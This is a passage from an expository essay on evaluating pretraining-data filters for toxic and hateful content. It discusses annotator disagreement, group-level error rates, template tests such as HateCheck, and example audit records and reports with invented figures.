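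Annotators also often disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found disagreement on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, every annotator considered the post at least offensive, and they disagreed only on whether it was hate speech. That disagreement doesn't affect the evaluation of a filter meant to remove both offensive posts and hate speech, but it affects what counts as an error for a filter meant to remove only hate speech.

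Labels can also depend on who assigns them. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected six ratings for each post about one of eight groups, three from members of that group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders tended to see more harm than members did in posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, and less in posts about Asians. The posts were machine-generated and the annotators all lived in the United States, so the rate may differ for web pages.

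Few datasets preserve this information. According to *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, more than half report nothing about their annotators. Dataset creators settled disagreements by majority vote in 48 of the datasets and discarded disputed items in nine others.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, point out that a vote among annotators doesn't show why they disagreed. Someone may have misunderstood the task, the policy may be vague, or the annotators may hold different values. Better training fixes misunderstandings and a clearer policy fixes vagueness, but when values differ, somebody has to decide whose view to follow. The researchers admit that vagueness and differing values are hard to separate, since clarifying a policy usually means taking a side.

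### Pages about a harm and pages that do harm

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no label with three: safe, topical and toxic. A topical page discusses a harm, while a toxic page promotes it or helps someone commit it. The paper applies these labels separately to five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Under illegal activities, IBM's explanation of ethical hacking is topical and a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. The health department's page on where to get tested would be topical, because the paper's definition of topical sexual content includes clinical health resources.

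They labelled a million pages from each of three datasets, including FineWeb, a filtered web corpus. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the precision of a filter that removed every toxic page, every topical page and nothing else. The calculation assumes that few pages have both labels.

| Dataset | Toxic | Topical | Precision if the filter removes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 55% |
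| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 24% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 27% |

A filter that recognises harmful subjects perfectly but can't tell discussion from promotion would be wrong about three-quarters of what it removed from C4 or FineWeb.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assigned the labels using a long prompt. To test the prompt, two in-house experts independently labelled 491 pages and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was fairly high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect). With this prompt, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages with a precision of 87%, compared with 51% and 80% for Perspective API. However, a broader GPT-4o prompt had first picked out candidates from a million pages, so the test could easily miss toxic pages that GPT-4o doesn't recognise.

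Mendu and colleagues then trained a smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on pages labelled using the prompt. Its precision was 88% and its recall 81%, but the test pages were labelled the same way, so these scores show how well HarmFormer reproduces the prompt's labels. On a separate public set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI, its precision was 64% and its recall 84%.

The results by category are more useful than the averages. HarmFormer's precision was 92% for sexual content but 59% for hate and violence, where it also missed more than half of the target pages. Most of its wrong flags were on "reporting" pages, which describe a hateful act or statement without endorsing it. HarmFormer was built to distinguish these pages from harmful ones.

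### An audit that asked about both kinds of harm

Stranisci and colleagues also asked what harm would follow from each choice. They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, looked for sentences that mention gender or regional origin, and ran four filters on them: C4's word list, the Hatebase list of slurs, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier trained further on posts from communities that Reddit had banned. At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences. The table shows, for some of the groups, the percentage of sentences that each filter flagged.

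| Sentences that mention | C4's list | Hatebase | Dolma's classifier | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 0.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 0.2 |
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 0.1 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 0.1 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2 | 3.0 | 31.0 | 0.0 |
| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.4 |

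The paper concludes that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups, but only C4's list clearly does. Hatebase and Dolma's classifier flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. The figure for Central America is so high that many of the sentences behind it may come from one kind of page, such as pornography.

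According to the paper, these percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they are also not shares of ordinary web text. The four figures in each row should then add up to at least 100%, but the row for men adds up to 77%. Either some unflagged sentences were included or the cut-off for a flag changed between steps. The set was still far from ordinary text, since C4's list removed only 2.3% of mentions of Western men in Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier study.

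Comparing filters only on sentences that at least one of them flagged can create a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose C4's list flags 20 of every 1,000 sentences about men and 20 of every 1,000 about women, while the other filters flag another 20 about men but only 10 about women. Among the flagged sentences, the list's rate is then 20 out of 40 (50%) for men and 20 out of 30 (67%) for women, even though it flags 2% of all sentences about each group.

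In the other half of the study, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and wrote, for each one, whether they would remove the document, what harm could follow from keeping it, and what harm could follow from removing it. The researchers sorted the written answers into categories, and the table shows the main categories.

| Subject | Harm if kept | Sentences | Harm if removed | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
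| Sex work | Treats sex workers as commodities | 41 | Makes sex workers less visible | 22 |
| Race | Racialised objectification | 32 | Loss of group representation | 37 |
| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Loss of a political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Loss of practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | Loss of first-person testimony | 16 |

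Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, but one student would have kept it because removing it would deprive people with the condition of health information. The students were less consistent about sex work. They marked an advert for webcam performers for removal because it objectified them, but recommended keeping an advert for call girls so that sex workers would stay visible. Their written reasons show that they were weighing two real harms, whereas yes-or-no answers alone would have made them look careless.

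Overall, the students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. How much weight can that figure bear? They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because both usually chose to keep the sentence. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46. Working backwards from these two numbers, chance agreement must have been about 72%:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.85 - 0.72}{1 - 0.72} \approx 0.46$$

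This implies that each student would have removed about 17% of the 500 sentences. They would have agreed on removing about 9%, and at least one would have removed about 24%. The share kept is 91% if both students must agree to remove a sentence, but 76% if one is enough. The paper doesn't explain how it combined their answers.

The sample was also weighted towards sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. Suppose people would keep 95% of these disputed sentences and 60% of the others. If 80% of the sample is disputed, people would keep 88% of the sampled sentences. But if only 40% of all flagged sentences are disputed, they would keep 74% of all flagged sentences.

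The students also had to decide about whole documents after seeing only single sentences, and a harmless sentence can come from a pornographic page. They said whether they would remove the text, not whether it met the filter's definition. Someone who keeps a sentence with a mild swear word may disagree with C4's makers about swearing. The 88.5% therefore counts both wrong removals and objections to the policy.

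Stranisci and colleagues fairly call the annotation a first-pass audit. It is good evidence that these filters flag a lot of text that careful readers would keep, since even the one-vote rule leaves about three-quarters of the sample in place. But it can't be used to estimate an error rate for any filter or group. The pair of harm questions is probably its most useful part, and any developer could add them to a review of removed text.

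### Error rates by group

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) presented an early method for scoring a classifier separately for each group. They calculate the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, for three kinds of toxic and harmless pair.

| Measure | Harmless comment | Toxic comment | A low value means |
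|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mentions the group | Mentions the group | The classifier can't tell the two apart within the group |
| BPSN AUC | Mentions the group | Doesn't mention it | Wrong removals are likely for the group |
| BNSP AUC | Doesn't mention it | Mentions the group | Misses are likely for the group |

On simple template sentences, an early version of Perspective API scored 0.98, 0.57 and 1.00 on these measures for the word "gay". It could separate toxic from harmless sentences about gay people almost perfectly. But a harmless sentence with the word "gay" scored higher than a toxic sentence without it about 43% of the time, so a threshold low enough to remove most toxic sentences would also remove many harmless ones about gay people. A later version raised the second score from 0.57 to 0.84.

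The measures don't depend on the base rate, which matters because comments that mention some groups are more often toxic. In the real comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, 28.4% of those that mentioned gay people or homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments. The measures don't depend on a threshold either, but a data filter uses one, so its developer also needs the error rates at that threshold. The measures also rely on correct labels.

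### Tests built from small changes

Another approach is to write sentences that differ in only one respect. Röttger and colleagues wrote 29 kinds of test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain harmless ones that look similar. One pair is "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants".

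A filter that removes both sentences is probably reacting to the word "immigrants", while one that keeps both misses plain hostility. Removing only the first is correct, but a filter could also do this by reacting to the word "hate", so the evaluation needs other pairs. A sentence such as "No Muslim deserves to die" tests whether the filter handles negation. In 2020, Perspective correctly classified 98.6% of the sentences that expressed strong hatred, 54.0% of the positive statements about groups and 3.8% of the negated sentences like this one.

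Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a filter lacks one particular weakness. Their test sentences average about nine words, so they can't replace a sample of real pages.

Others have since extended the method. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten more languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. *SITO* (2026) uses small edits to audit a commercial safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. Current models still fail on simple cases. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), two of three language models flagged text in which a person describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing.

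Wang and Song used 421 HateCheck sentence templates in which only the group's name changes across seven groups. Each of their four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%. Yet one model missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. Its written explanations treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but called the version about trans people hate speech.

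They then added HateCheck's definition to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it did not close the gap for women. It doesn't mention immigration status, and the same model's extra misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. An evaluation should therefore record the exact wording that a labeller or filter received.

Fixed templates can also show that a gap between groups comes partly from differences in the test sentences. Another model wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. The excess shrank to 3.6 points on identical sentences. Eight of the 13 wrong flags were on reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups.

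Sabadin and colleagues show why an evaluation needs to record both harmless text that is wrongly flagged and harmful text that is missed. They ran five systems on test sentences in eleven languages. A word list wrongly flagged 52.7% of the harmless English sentences and only 4.3% of the Arabic ones. By that measure it seemed to treat Arabic much better, but it also missed every Arabic sentence that expressed hate without slurs or profanity. They also warn against reporting only the gap between the best and worst groups. With ten groups of 100 cases, all with a true error rate of 10%, chance alone produces an average gap of 9.2 percentage points.

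### A record for one decision

Reviewers can combine these methods in a short record for each removed page they read. The table shows an example for the health department's page, with invented entries and an assumed threshold of 0.30. The last column gives the source of each idea, but the combination of fields is a synthesis, not a published standard.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Sexually explicit text meant to arouse (version 1) | Synthesis, prompted by Wang and Song |
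| Reason for removal | Blocklist matched "sex"; classifier scored 0.31 | Ordinary filter log |
| Subject and treatment | Sexual content, topical | Mendu and colleagues |
| Source and group | County health department; no particular group | Borkan and colleagues for the group |
| Harm if kept | Reviewer A: none. Reviewer B: describes sex acts | Stranisci and colleagues |
| Harm if removed | Less information on where to get tested | Stranisci and colleagues |
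| First labels | A: wrong removal. B: uncertain | Xin's study of decontamination |
| Cause of disagreement | The definition doesn't cover clinical descriptions | Oesterling and colleagues |
| Outcome | Wrong removal under version 2 of the definition | Synthesis |

Reviewer B hesitated because the page explains in plain terms which sex acts transmit which infections. The developer adds a sentence to the definition saying that clinical descriptions are not target content, because a third reviewer could break the tie on this page but the same problem would come up on the next clinic's page. Both reviewers then call the page a wrong removal. The record keeps their first answers, and the developer has to recheck other pages that reviewers judged under the old wording.

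A developer building a model for young children might decide the opposite and exclude all descriptions of sex acts. The removal would then be correct, but the record would still show that the model had lost information about testing, which a plain "correct" label would leave out.

### A one-page report for the whole filter

Some papers already publish parts of such a report. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a filter for text about AI and gives its purpose, the share of pretraining data it flagged (9.30%) and the decision to favour recall over precision. *Poly-Guard* (2025) breaks down guardrail models' wrong flags by subject area and type of risk. The example report below, for a filter that removes sexual content from ten million pages, is again a synthesis with invented numbers.

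| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Sexually explicit text meant to arouse, excluding clinical descriptions (version 2) |
| Removed | 400,000 pages |
| Reasons | All matched a listed word and scored above 0.30; 90,000 matched only "sex" |
| Errors by topic | Wrong removals were 5% of removals from adult sites, 75% of those about health and 40% of the rest |
| Errors by source | Wrong removals were 70% of removals from government sites and 35% of those from forums |
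| Errors by group | The filter removed 1.2% of harmless pages about women and 0.8% of those about men |
| Misses | None in 3,000 retained pages, so up to 0.1% of retained pages could be target content |
| Disagreement | First labels differed on 14% of pages, mostly over clinical text and art |
| Unresolved | 4% of removals |

The real report would also give a margin of error for each rate. The entry on groups follows a recommendation by Stranisci and colleagues that makers of word lists publish how often their lists flag text about different groups. Reporting both misses and wrong removals follows Sabadin and colleagues.

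The figures by topic come from 200 removed pages in each of three categories:

| Topic | Pages removed | Wrong in sample | Unresolved in sample | Estimated wrong removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult sites | 240,000 | 10 | 4 | 12,000 |
| Health | 40,000 | 150 | 20 | 30,000 |
| Everything else | 120,000 | 80 | 12 | 48,000 |
| Total | 400,000 | 240 | 36 | 90,000 |

About 22.5% of removals were wrong, or 26.5% if every unresolved case was also a mistake. Precision is therefore between 73.5% and 77.5%, which many developers would accept. But if the filter retained 160,000 harmless health pages, it removed 30,000 out of 190,000, or 16%, compared with 0.9% of harmless pages overall. A developer who sees this can restore health pages or retrain the classifier on them and keep the rest of the filter.

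### Objections to finer-grained evaluation

More categories need more labels. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that detecting when one group's error rate is 20% instead of 10% takes about 200 cases per group, and a developer needs that many for every combination they want to compare. Ten topics, five groups and two kinds of error would need 20,000 labels. But a developer doesn't have to cross every category with every other. The topic table above needed 600 pages and already showed the main problem.

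Language models can supply more labels. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that a majority vote of several models labelled election-related posts about as well as people did, at a lower cost. But voting doesn't remove mistakes that the models share. The four models that Wang and Song tested were all wrong together on 26 sentences, compared with about 3 if their errors had been independent. People still need to check a sample, and for a very small group, evaluators may have to report that nobody has measured the error rate.

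Group labels are unreliable. Random mistakes usually make a gap look smaller. If one in five pages labelled as group B belongs to group A, a true difference of 10 points will appear as 8. Other mistakes can create a gap, as may have happened when a dialect model classed lists of rap artists as African American English. Human labels help. For example, annotators working for Borkan and colleagues could recognise "same-sex marriage" as a reference to gay people even though it contains no obvious identity term. Templates with swapped group names avoid the problem because the test's writer chooses the group. But templates are short and artificial, so a gap that appears in both templates and real pages is much stronger evidence than a gap in only one.

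A developer could also game a detailed report. Defining target content as "anything that scores above 0.30" would give the example filter perfect precision. Merging health with "everything else" would hide the worst result in an average of 49%. A developer could even train a filter on the public test sentences. Röttger and colleagues suggest training on similar cases to fix weaknesses. This may well improve the filter, but it makes a high test score less informative.

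Developers can make this harder by publishing the definition and categories before anyone reads the sample, and by letting an outside team draw the sample. Sabadin and colleagues also recommend keeping test sets out of training data and replacing them regularly. Someone determined to cheat still could, but a single accuracy figure is even easier to game, because a filter that removed nothing in this example would score about 97%.
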